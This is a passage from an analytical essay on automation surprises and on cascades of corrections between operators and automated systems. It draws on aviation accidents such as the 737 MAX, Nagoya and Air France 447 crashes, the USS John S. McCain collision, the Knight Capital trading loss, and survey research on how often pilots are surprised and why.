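Another crew had flown the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta the evening before, with the same fault. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, and they eventually switched off the stabiliser motor, trimmed with the hand wheel and completed the flight with the stick shaker still going.

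### What Boeing expected pilots to do

A September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS input, pull back to hold the nose up and promptly trim away the extra force. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow the memorised runaway-stabiliser procedure and switch the motor off.

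Boeing had tested its assumptions about how pilots would respond in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it had not simulated the false sensor reading that could activate MCAS, so its test pilots had to explain only the nose-down movement, without the stick shaker and other alerts. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews who experienced the real fault had responded as Boeing assumed.

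Landman and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale, although their pilots faced only one stall with a familiar remedy. If an assessment assumes that pilots will immediately respond as trained, that assumption needs to be tested with pilots who don't know what is coming and who get every alert the fault would produce.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

By March 2019 Boeing and the American regulator had told airlines how to respond, and the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS. The plane's left sensor failed soon after take-off and set off the captain's stick shaker. After the crew raised the flaps and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor at the first officer's suggestion.

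This was the right procedure, but they followed it while the stabiliser was still holding the nose down. They had also left the engines at take-off thrust, so the aircraft was going very fast, and the force of the air made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The flight data suggest that they then switched the motor back on. They trimmed the nose up only briefly, MCAS operated again, and the aircraft dived after about six minutes in the air.

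Knowing about MCAS therefore helped this crew identify the problem but did not save them. They still had to manage speed, trim and several alerts at once, in the right order and within a few minutes.

### Where the investigators disagreed

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. They found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. They also criticised the aircraft's maintenance, the reliance on one sensor and the absence of MCAS from the manuals. The list also included the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication, and the investigators noted that similar weaknesses had appeared in training.

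Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named repeated MCAS inputs as the most probable cause and described the system's activation as unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. It wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of the electric trim and failure to manage thrust. France's investigators also thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

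The NTSB was probably right that recovery was possible, since the Lion Air captain had countered MCAS 21 times with the electric trim. But Boeing may still have been wrong to count on crews recovering, because only one of the three crews who faced the fault landed safely.

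## How corrections on both sides make matters worse

On Lion Air flight 610, the captain and the software kept reversing each other's corrections. This pattern can produce what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident, in which the responses to a small problem do most of the damage. The idea came from research on operating room incidents. Aviation investigators often classify such crashes as "controlled flight into terrain". Woods and Sarter think "managed flight into terrain" would describe some of them better, because the automation flies the aircraft while the crew manages the automation.

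Woods and Sarter suggest that these accidents can be recognised by reviewers' complaints afterwards that all the necessary data was available but nobody put it together. This is a weak test, because people who know the outcome can say this about almost any accident. Their warning about remedies is more useful. So many steps contribute to a "going sour" accident that a reviewer can always find one where a small change, such as a clearer checklist or an extra reminder, would have prevented it. They think these changes may help a little but miss the larger problem of the whole system's complexity.

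### Why trouble creates more work

Woods and Sarter explain part of the process with their escalation principle. The worse the trouble, or the faster events move, the more information people have to handle and the more they have to monitor and discuss. If the automation is awkward to use, it adds work at the same moment. Wiener had called this "clumsy automation". Finding a badly lit button is a small nuisance during a quiet cruise, but at Perth it occupied both pilots while their aircraft descended towards the ground.

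A crew can go suddenly from keeping up to falling behind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a crew can handle ten tasks a minute. On a normal approach, the flight produces five and the automation one, so they have time to spare. When something goes wrong, the flight produces eight and the automation four. The crew now falls behind by two tasks every minute, and some of the tasks they haven't handled, such as correcting a falling airspeed, will create more work later. With simpler automation that still produced only one, they would have kept up. The principle is qualitative, and Woods and Sarter do not say how fast the burden grows.

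The sociologist Charles Perrow had made the related argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. He called it tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little room to stop or try something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom brings down another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and extra safety devices may not help such a system because they add complexity.

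Perrow's argument is difficult to test because complexity and coupling are hard to measure. It also does more to explain how a small fault can spread than why the people trying to contain it so often make it worse.

### When pilot and autopilot have different targets

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow with 109 people on board. The controller told the crew to abandon the landing because the runway was not clear. They selected go-around mode with the autopilot on, and the aircraft began to climb. The captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward.

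The column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the horizontal tail. The rest of that tail, the stabiliser, can also tilt. It moves slowly but has a larger effect, and normally it means the pilot or autopilot doesn't have to hold the elevators deflected constantly. The captain's push lowered the nose below the autopilot's target, so the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose back up. According to BEA, France's accident investigator, the captain's push moved the elevators to 14 degrees nose-down, and the autopilot moved the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose-up.

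The autopilot was designed not to disconnect in response to force on the column while the aircraft was below the altitude the crew had selected for the go-around, so the captain could not end the conflict by pushing harder. It disconnected when the aircraft reached that altitude. At that point the stabiliser was set to raise the nose, and the engines' high power was also raising it. Even with the column pushed forward, the elevators were not strong enough to overcome both.

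The nose rose almost to the vertical and the aircraft stalled. It then dived, gained speed and climbed steeply again. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* lists four stalls, the last after a climb to 11,755 feet, while BEA's short summary gives three. The pilot regained control by reducing engine power, and the crew landed safely.

Neither correction was unreasonable in itself. The captain wanted a gentler climb, and the autopilot was following the settings for a go-around. But each side's correction widened the gap the other was correcting, so the stabiliser kept moving.

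A similar conflict killed 264 people three years later. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) reconstructs the last 100 seconds. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered go-around mode, whose lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob, where a pilot's fingers can easily catch it. The aircraft rose above its descent path, and the first officer pushed the column forward to return to it. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, which came on in go-around mode.

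Within another 19 seconds, the stabiliser had reached its nose-up limit. The first officer's push had been hiding the stabiliser's effect. The captain had also called for less thrust, which lowered the nose, so for a few seconds the aircraft descended as the pilots wanted and their correction seemed to work. The first officer apparently pressed the stabiliser adjustment switch three times. That would have been the right remedy in manual flight, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is on.

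The captain had read the mode correctly, and twice pointed out that they were still in go-around. The pilots seem to have tried to leave that mode by pressing the button for land mode. On this aircraft, that button alone does not cancel a go-around, and a pilot must select other modes first. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study had similar trouble getting out of approach mode.

The first officer then disconnected the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. Eight seconds later, the stall protection automatically increased the thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so the extra thrust raised the nose further. The captain took over, pushed the column all the way forward and asked, "What's the matter with this?" The nose reached 52 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

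The commission thought the crew might have believed that a pilot could override the autopilot by force. This was partly true, because A300 pilots can use the column to help the autopilot while it captures the glideslope or localiser. The captain's experience with Boeing 747s may also have encouraged the belief. If the crew did believe this, they applied a rule from one mode to another, an error that resembles what Javaux called inferential simplification. The manual warned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode, but the commission found the manual's descriptions hard to understand.

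BEA found the same general pattern in seven accidents and incidents between 1989 and 1994. In each, part of the automation was on and a pilot overrode it or acted against its guidance, sometimes without realising it. The automation reacted, and the crew either did not notice the result or lost time trying to explain it. BEA chose these cases because they were alike, so they show how the conflict works but not how common it is.

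In one of them, an Air France Boeing 747 was landing in Tahiti in September 1993 when the autothrottle started a go-around that the pilots did not want. The copilot failed to find the disconnect button and instead held the thrust levers back by hand. This worked until about two seconds before touchdown, when one lever slipped out of the copilot's hand and moved to full forward thrust without the crew noticing. The aircraft left the runway and ended up in the lagoon, though nobody was hurt. Two of Sarter and Woods's pilots had said they might hold the levers back by hand in an abandoned take-off, a method that can fail suddenly, as it did in Tahiti.

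### When corrections arrive late

Even when a pilot and an aircraft have the same target, an error can grow if corrections arrive too late. Engineers describe this with the crossover model, which Duane McRuer and colleagues developed in the 1960s. They studied people who were using a control to keep something on target, and found that people adapt to the vehicle they are controlling. A person will respond differently to a sluggish vehicle than to a lively one, so that the person and vehicle together behave in roughly the same way:

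rate of correction = ωc × (error τ seconds ago)

The error is the distance from the target, such as ten degrees of unwanted bank. The crossover frequency, ωc, sets how strongly the operator corrects. If ωc is 3, ten degrees of bank leads to a correction of 30 degrees per second. The total delay in seconds, τ, includes the operator's reaction time and any lag in the controls.

Engineers usually write the model as

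ωc·e^(−τs)/s

The constant e is about 2.718, and s is the variable of the Laplace transform, a method for turning equations about change over time into algebra. The term e^(−τs) represents the delay. Dividing by s represents accumulation, because a vehicle moves further the longer a correction lasts. ωc is in radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians, so 3 radians per second is about one cycle every two seconds. An operator can follow slower changes fairly well but cannot keep up with much faster ones.

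If the vehicle is swinging from side to side, a correction that lags by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, adds to the swing instead of reducing it. Accumulation always accounts for 90 degrees of lag. At the crossover frequency, the delay adds ωc × τ radians, and one radian is about 57.3 degrees. The amount left before the correction starts to do harm is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ωc × τ

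The loop is stable only if this is above zero, so ωc × τ must be below π/2, or about 1.57. The last column of the table compares each swing with the previous swing to the same side.

| ωc (radians per second) | Delay τ (seconds) | ωc × τ | Phase margin | Size of each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 38° | 0.14 times |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | −13° | 1.45 times |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 21° | 0.44 times |

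The swings die out almost at once when the delay is 0.3 seconds, but grow by nearly half each time when it is 0.6 seconds. Even with the longer delay, the operator can make the loop stable again by correcting a third less strongly, as in the last row. This takes some discipline, since a growing swing makes most people want to correct harder.

Engineers call the result a pilot-involved oscillation. The older name, "pilot-induced oscillation", suggested that the pilot was at fault, although the pilot and the aircraft produce the oscillation together.

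The model covers continuous control, in which a person keeps adjusting towards a known target, but not mode confusion or disagreement about the target. The first officer at Nagoya pushed in the same direction for most of a minute, so reacting a few tenths of a second faster would not have helped.

### When the right correction brings the warning back

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The inconsistent speed readings also switched the flight controls to a mode in which the sidestick directly moved the surfaces that control roll and the computers no longer prevented a stall.

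The aircraft began to roll in the turbulence, and the pilot flying made corrections so large that they kept it rocking. This looks like a pilot-involved oscillation, although the investigators did not publish the figures needed to check it against the crossover model. The pilot also pulled the nose up, so the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

The flight director may then have encouraged the climb. It shows its guidance as two bars on each pilot's main display, and these disappeared and came back several times as the speed readings changed. When they came back shortly before the stall, the flight director was in vertical speed mode, with a target climb of 1,400 feet per minute. This mode takes its initial target from the aircraft's vertical speed when the mode engages. The target therefore came from the pilot's own climb, and a pilot who followed the bars would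 have kept climbing. Neither pilot mentioned the change of mode, and the investigators think the pilot flying may have believed that following the bars would hold the cruising altitude.

The other copilot saw that they were climbing and asked the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying corrected too little, but enough for the other copilot to go back to looking for the fault. The other copilot changed the source of the speed shown on the right-hand display, probably to give the pilot flying a good reading. The original source was about to recover, so the change kept a false speed on the screen for longer.

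The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had sounded for most of the time since the disconnection, and two brief stall warnings near the start may have made the warning seem unreliable. The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. Pilots had learned to associate shaking with both a stall and excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

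The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treat those readings as invalid, to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow to move the sensors properly. The stall had become so deep that the measured speeds fell below this limit.

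From then on, a pilot who judged each movement by its effect on the stall warning would have learned to do the wrong thing. Lowering the nose made the stall slightly less severe, but it also made the angle readings valid again, which set off the warning. The warning stopped when the pilot raised the nose, even though this made the stall worse. The investigators found that on at least two occasions the pilot lowered the nose, heard the warning return and responded by pulling up.

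This loop probably did not cause the crash. By the time the warning first stopped, the aircraft may have been beyond recovery, and the crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of correct warning. The intermittent warning did more to confuse the captain, who returned to the cockpit at about the time it first stopped. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, and everyone on board died.

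In the earlier accident at Nagoya, the A300's stall warning sounded for two seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Its speed had dropped below 75 knots, at which point its computer also rejected the angle reading. Rejecting the reading at low speed makes sense on the ground, where a stationary aircraft cannot stall, but in flight it can remove the warning during the most extreme kind of stall.

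### When nobody is sure who has control

People can also make good corrections for a problem that does not exist. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the engines. To share the work, the commanding officer ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the engine thrust at the neighbouring station.

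Steering moved to the lee helm by mistake during the transfer. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that steering was in backup manual mode, which allowed one station to take control without the other agreeing. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. But Baird Maritime's *NTSB identifies insufficient training, lack of oversight in McCain collision* reports that steering was available the whole time at a different station.

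The ship had needed a little right rudder to keep straight. When control moved, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn slowly to the left, or port, which fitted the belief that the steering had failed. The commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, a sensible response to a steering failure in heavy traffic. The lee helmsman slowed only the port engine. The starboard engine was then pushing harder than the port engine, and the NTSB found that this made the ship turn to port faster. Nobody on the bridge was checking what the lee helmsman did, so nobody noticed that the two throttles no longer matched.

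The crew also tried to regain control from aft steering, a backup station near the stern. Someone there briefly turned the rudder to port by accident, which delayed the turn away from danger. About three minutes after the report of lost steering, the destroyer crossed into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports ten deaths, 48 injuries and more than $223 million in damage.

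The order to slow down and the move to aft steering would have made sense if the steering had failed. It hadn't, and the crew only needed to find out which station had control. Their corrections created a real problem, uneven thrust, which looked like more evidence of a steering failure. Something similar happened at Perth, where the first officer kept trying to fly by hand after the captain had switched the autopilot back on.

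Investigators blamed more than the steering system. According to Professional Mariner's *Report cites 'sudden turn' by USS John S. McCain before fatal collision*, Singapore's investigators traced the turn to missteps after the transfer that left the crew confused about which station was steering. The NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, as the probable cause and listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The Naval Safety Command also criticised the decision to transfer thrust in such crowded water. The commanding officer had meant to reduce the helmsman's workload, but the transfer added a complicated task just as the traffic was becoming more demanding, much as the escalation principle would predict.

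### When a repair spreads the fault

Operators can also do damage by changing the parts of a system that are still working. The American trading firm Knight Capital did this on 1 August 2012, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission described in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders for shares into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. It ran on eight servers. One of its functions, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the code. In 2005, the firm moved the part of the program that counted how many shares it had already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending orders even once the customer's order had been filled.

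In July 2012, Knight replaced the old Power Peg function with new code for a different kind of order. The new code reused the order marker, or flag, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

The same flag therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth, so the servers were in effect in different modes. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

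When trading began, the eighth server flooded the market with orders. Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old code on all eight, while orders with the flag kept arriving. The seven servers that had been handling these orders properly now activated Power Peg too.

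Going back to the previous version of a program is a standard remedy when a new version seems to cause trouble. It was reasonable to try it here, because the trouble had started on the day Knight began using the new code. But the old version was safe only if no incoming orders carried the flag, and the engineers restored it without stopping those orders, which gave every server the same fault.

In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Commission criticised the firm for lacking adequate controls and written procedures for responding to a serious malfunction. A rule to stop trading before diagnosing the problem would have limited the loss, even if the engineers had taken just as long to find the cause.

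### What stops most cascades

Most surprises do not turn into sequences like these. According to Woods and Sarter, this is because experienced people usually avoid or interrupt trouble, and because a sequence becomes dangerous only when several weaknesses coincide. For example, a crew may be tired and communicating badly during an unusual flight that their training did not cover.

After a wrong correction, people need time to try another. In an aircraft, much of that time comes from height. BEA's *Report on the incident on 24 September 1994 during approach to Orly* describes a stall much like the one at Nagoya. An A310 of the Romanian airline Tarom was approaching Paris with 186 people on board when the crew extended the flaps just above the speed limit for them. A speed protection changed the autoflight mode and the engines gained power. The crew pushed forward on the controls to stop the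 nose rising, while the stabiliser moved to raise it. The nose reached 60 degrees and the aircraft stalled at about 4,100 feet. The crew regained control about 800 feet above the ground.

They had used roughly 3,000 feet to recover. The aircraft at Nagoya reached only about 1,730 feet, so even a good recovery might not have saved it after it stalled. The Interflug aircraft was above 4,000 feet when it first stalled, according to the Aviation Safety Network, which gave its crew time for several failed attempts. But extra time helps only if the crew changes its approach. Air France 447 reached about 38,000 feet and took more than three minutes to fall, and its crew never recognised the stall.

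Skilled operators often stop a cascade before anyone recognizes it. Woods and Sarter found that airlines and pilots had found many ways to cope with awkward automation. They avoided some features, restricted others to quiet parts of the flight, and passed on warnings about the rest. These habits prevent accidents, but they also hide how much the design depends on them. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots had more to learn about the new systems while airlines were under pressure to shorten the courses, and one said the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off".

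Switching to a simpler level of automation helps because it removes one of the two controllers. Airbus's procedures told A330 pilots to disconnect an automatic system if it behaved unexpectedly and they could not immediately explain why. Pilots do not always have to fly manually. They can often have the autopilot hold a heading and an altitude, for instance, instead of following the stored flight path.

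Turning off the automation does not undo what it has already done, so the timing matters a great deal. At Nagoya, the first officer disconnected the autopilots 31 seconds after they came on, when the stabiliser had already been at its limit for 12 seconds. Woods and Sarter criticise designs that offer only a choice between fully automatic and fully manual control, because the person takes over in the middle of a worsening situation and loses the automation's help. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected by itself, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do.

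The Interflug pilot regained control by reducing engine power, without first correcting the stabiliser. This removed one of the two forces raising the nose, and the elevators could then counter the other. At Nagoya, the captain also briefly reduced power during the final climb, but the aircraft was already losing speed and one of the pilots pushed the levers forward again.

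## How often surprises happen and how often they end in accidents

Automation surprises airline pilots fairly often, and they nearly always recover without harm. The best estimate of the rate comes from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), which surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experiences about three surprises a year.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses the same survey and describes it in more detail. The researchers recruited pilots through their professional association, websites and preflight briefings. They asked each pilot about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 pilots described an event. Many of these events were probably mild. For example, one pilot explained that an aircraft already on an approach can turn back towards the start if the crew programs a new approach. The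 pilot understood why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

The pilots made a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one every 110 flights. In about 90% of the events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or an unsafe speed. The other 10% come to about 0.3 a year, so a pilot would have an event worth reporting about once every three years. De Boer and Hurts put the interval at one to three years.

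Only one of the 180 events damaged anything, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the share of events that cause damage runs from one in 7,000 to one in 33.

The estimate of three a year depends on pilots' memories. They probably forget trivial surprises sooner than frightening ones, so the survey may undercount surprises and make the typical one look more serious than it is. The pilots also volunteered, and those with a surprise to report may have been keener to take part. On the other hand, the survey excludes pilots who died in accidents and misses every case of mode confusion that the pilot never discovered.

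De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and in duty periods of over eight hours. Mauro and colleagues found that experienced pilots were no better at explaining surprises. Both findings can be true, because pilots can learn to avoid a situation without learning why it arises.

### What crews report

A more serious set of surprises comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the American scheme that offers some amnesty for voluntary reports. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found 558 reports from airline crews in its 2012 records that mentioned automation, and judged that 234 of them described a surprise.

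In 64% of the 234 cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In the largest group, 48 cases, the aircraft flew above or below its planned path. In another 9%, the crew caught an unexpected control movement before it had much effect. The remaining cases involved only the automatic systems or their displays, such as when an autopilot disconnected or data disappeared from the flight management computer.

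Arrival and approach accounted for 55% of the surprises, and cruise for only 13%. Controllers give crews a lot of instructions before landing, and crews use the automation heavily to follow them. A pilot's error may also have no effect until an hour later, when the aircraft reaches that part of the route.

Trippe and Mauro could identify what led to the surprise in 213 cases. They attributed 66% of these to pilots' actions, and they also looked at what the pilots were responding to. The table combines the two results.

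| What led to the surprise | Share of the 213 cases |
|---|---|
| A pilot's action while following a controller's instruction | 34% |
| A pilot's action while dealing with equipment trouble | 13% |
| A pilot's action with no such prompt | 18% |
| The automatic flight system or another aircraft system | 24% |
| Weather or other outside conditions | 7% |
| Something else | 3% |

Someone could therefore truthfully blame pilots for 66% of these surprises or for 18%, depending on how far back they trace the causes. Suppose a controller changes the route during a busy arrival. The pilot reprograms the computer in a hurry and makes a mistake, and a few minutes later the aircraft turns the wrong way. The mistake caused the wrong turn, but the pilot would not have made it without the late route change.

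Some of the causes are uncertain because crews who blamed a faulty component often said they had contacted maintenance but rarely reported what the engineers found. In some of those cases, the automation may have been responding correctly to an input the crew had forgotten, as at Perth. Pilots often complain that the computer "drops" points from their route by itself. Trippe and Mauro could trace 11 such cases, and in all of them the pilots' own actions had led the computer to drop the points.

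These reports cannot show how often surprises happen, because most surprises must go unreported. At the Dutch rate, about 80 pilots would have 234 surprises in a year. Even if pilots reported only the surprises that put the aircraft in an undesired state, about 800 pilots would file 234 reports in a year, and American airlines employ tens of thousands of pilots. The surprises that pilots do report are also unlikely to be typical.

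The amnesty probably influences which surprises pilots report, because they have more reason to want it when a controller has seen their mistake than when they corrected it unnoticed. Air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the crew, or at the same time, in 20% of Trippe and Mauro's cases, and in 69% of those where the aircraft had left its course. None of the Dutch pilots said that a controller had discovered their latest surprise. If pilots are more likely to report mistakes that controllers have seen, the reports exaggerate how far aircraft stray and how often controllers notice a problem before the crew does.

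In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell how the crew recovered, pilots took manual control in 45% and used some level of automation in the rest.

### What accident samples can show

Accident investigations are much more thorough than voluntary reports, but they cover far fewer events. A large American working group tried to address this by comparing several sources. Its members came from the regulator, airlines, manufacturers and research organisations, and included Sarter and Woods. Their report, PARC/CAST (2013), named after the two committees that set up the group, covers 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, 734 voluntary American reports, and data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights.

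Mode selection errors appeared in 27% of the accidents. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of them, and were so little involved in the flying that they were not ready to take over in more than half. The working group took these judgements from the original investigators without reanalysing the accidents. It also warned that the percentages do not show how often these problems occur in everyday flying.

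The share of accidents that involve an error does not show how dangerous the error is. For that, a researcher also needs to know how common it is on flights in general:

relative risk = (share of accidents with the error) ÷ (share of all flights with the error)

If pilots make a mode selection error on 1% of all flights, the 27% figure would mean that a flight with such an error is 27 times as likely as the average flight to end in an accident. If they make one on 20% of flights, it would be only 1.35 times as likely.

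The working group's figures for equipment malfunctions show how misleading such a comparison can be. Malfunctions were a threat on 20% of the observed ordinary flights but a factor in only 15% of the accidents. Taken literally, these figures would give a relative risk of 0.75, meaning that malfunctions made accidents less likely. The two percentages probably count different things, since an observer can record any malfunction that adds to the crew's work, while an investigator lists only those that seem to have contributed to the accident. Malfunctions appeared in over half of the major incidents, many of which are on record because the crew dealt with a malfunction successfully.

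The sources allow a very rough estimate of how often a surprise ends in an accident. The 26 accidents took place over about 13 years, or two a year. If the world had 200,000 airline pilots and each had three surprises a year, there would be 600,000 surprises a year, or 300,000 for every accident. But the working group's list was not complete, and some of the accidents on it may not have begun with a surprise. Two pilots can also report the same event, and Dutch pilots may not be typical. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even then only a tiny fraction of surprises would end in an accident.

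Findings from the many harmless surprises may not apply to the few fatal ones. PARC/CAST describes the relationship between incidents and accidents as complex. Crews usually have time to think during a harmless surprise, but the crews in the accidents described in the previous section had very little. A remedy that halved the number of harmless surprises might therefore not reduce the number of fatal ones.

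Legal worries also limit what researchers can learn. Some airlines refused to share their internal safety reports with the working group after such reports had been used in a court case. Manufacturers said that concern about liability discouraged them from releasing data on design weaknesses, and that they sometimes avoided improving a system because the change might look like an admission that it was defective.

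Other collections of accidents are useful for their lessons but not for their numbers. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) reports 37 accidents in its abstract but 38 events in its text. Some of these were not accidents, such as the confusing remote control of a video recorder. Others were as serious as the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet fighters shot down after it strayed off course in the wrong autopilot mode.

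Sheridan and Nadler sorted the causes into design, procedures, management and training, and assigned most events to more than one category. They concluded that poor design of the whole system of people and machines was to blame in almost every case, and that most of the failures came from overlooking something fairly simple. They may well be right, but they relied on their own judgement to sort the causes. They had also chosen the events to illustrate lessons for designers, so we would expect many of them to involve poor design.

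### Accidents that automation prevented

A list of accidents involving automation leaves out the accidents that automation prevented. PARC/CAST says automated systems have contributed greatly to airline safety, partly by reducing pilots' workload. Aircraft that were under full control used to fly into the ground much more often. Regulators greatly reduced this risk by requiring equipment that warns crews about terrain ahead and introducing approaches with vertical as well as sideways guidance.

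The working group's other example is US Airways flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds had disabled its engines. Everyone on board survived. The Airbus A320 has a protection that limits how far a pilot can raise the nose, which helps to prevent a stall, and the NTSB found that it had helped on this flight. On the Tarom flight near Paris, an automatic speed protection started the trouble. Similar protections can help in one situation and harm in another, so a count of only the harmful cases is little help in deciding whether to install them.

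Pilots also prevent accidents. The working group found that pilots frequently deal with risks before anything goes wrong, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Very few sources record this, so a list of pilots' errors is as one-sided as a list of automation's failures. Neither list can show whether automating more of the pilot's work would make flying safer.

### Complacency or failed coordination

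Researchers also disagree about why surprises happen. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey argued that people who trust automation too much stop checking it properly. As De Boer and Dekker describe this theory, every period without trouble makes operators more complacent, so they pay less attention to the automation and lose track of what it is doing. A single bad experience may considerably reduce their trust and break the pattern.

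Dekker, Woods and others think surprises come from poor coordination between people and machines. They point to systems that act without a command, give weak feedback and are hard to understand. De Boer and Dekker object to the word "complacency" because they think it blames the operator without explaining anything. Saying that a pilot missed a mode change because of complacency is circular if the only evidence of complacency is the missed mode change.

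Calling an operator complacent also requires a standard for how often they should have checked. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that such a standard is needed, and their theory compares the operator's attention with an optimal allocation. But the optimum is hard to determine. A pilot who seldom looks at the mode display may be neglecting it, or may be sensibly spending the time on speed and altitude.

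If complacency causes most surprises, airlines and manufacturers should help operators resist it. If poor coordination is the main cause, they should improve the automation and prepare crews for confusing situations.

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to test the complacency theory against Rankin and colleagues' account, in which people have to reframe events that do not fit their expectations. They argued that the two theories predict different answers to three questions.

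| Question | Complacency theory predicts | Reframing theory predicts | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the surprise reduce your trust in the automation? | Often, and considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a large loss |
| How did you discover it? | Through an alert or a colleague | By yourself | 89% noticed it themselves; 7% through an alert; 5% through a colleague |
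| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% blamed a system malfunction; 24% wrong manual input; 19% lack of knowledge |

Pilots named complacency or too much trust 38 times and poor awareness 25 times. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the reframing theory fitted better on all three questions, but each result is weaker than it looks.

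The first result is evidence against the idea that one bad experience usually destroys trust. But Parasuraman and Manzey said only that such an experience may reduce trust considerably, and 41% of the pilots reported some loss. A pilot who discovers that the aircraft followed a mistyped instruction has no reason to trust the aircraft less. Most of these pilots had also flown for years and had presumably met many surprises, so they would have learned little from one more.

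The second result follows partly from the wording of the survey. Pilots had to recall a moment when they had exclaimed at what the automation was doing, and people generally exclaim at things they have noticed. A complacent pilot could also report noticing the problem themselves, even if the aircraft had already been off course for two minutes. It would have been more useful to ask how long the change went unnoticed.

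De Boer and Dekker report that the answers to both questions were highly statistically significant, but their test only compared the answers with an even spread across the options. For the question about trust, an even spread would be 30 pilots choosing each of the six ratings. Neither theory predicts an even spread, so ruling it out does not help us choose between the theories.

The third result has the most problems. De Boer and Dekker put complacency at 12%, which is its share of the 315 reasons that pilots gave. Pilots could give several reasons for one event, so complacency's share of the 180 events is higher, at 21%. The 63% for system malfunction must be a share of events, because 63% of the 315 reasons would be about 198 malfunctions, more than the number of events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed complacency slightly more often than lack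 of knowledge, the opposite of what the reframing theory predicts.

Pilots in the survey also rated how often each cause contributes to surprises in general, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust averaged 2.9. This difference favours the reframing theory but is very small.

The most common answer, system malfunction, does not clearly support either theory. De Boer and Dekker counted it as a sign that pilots misunderstood the system, because aviation equipment rarely breaks. There is some support for this reading in the Perth crew's report that their autopilot had failed, and in Pizziol and colleagues' experiment, where most pilots thought the same when theirs was working normally. But if most pilots misjudged what the machine had done, researchers seem to have little reason to trust what they say about themselves. Pilots may also be unwilling to admit complacency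 or unaware of it.

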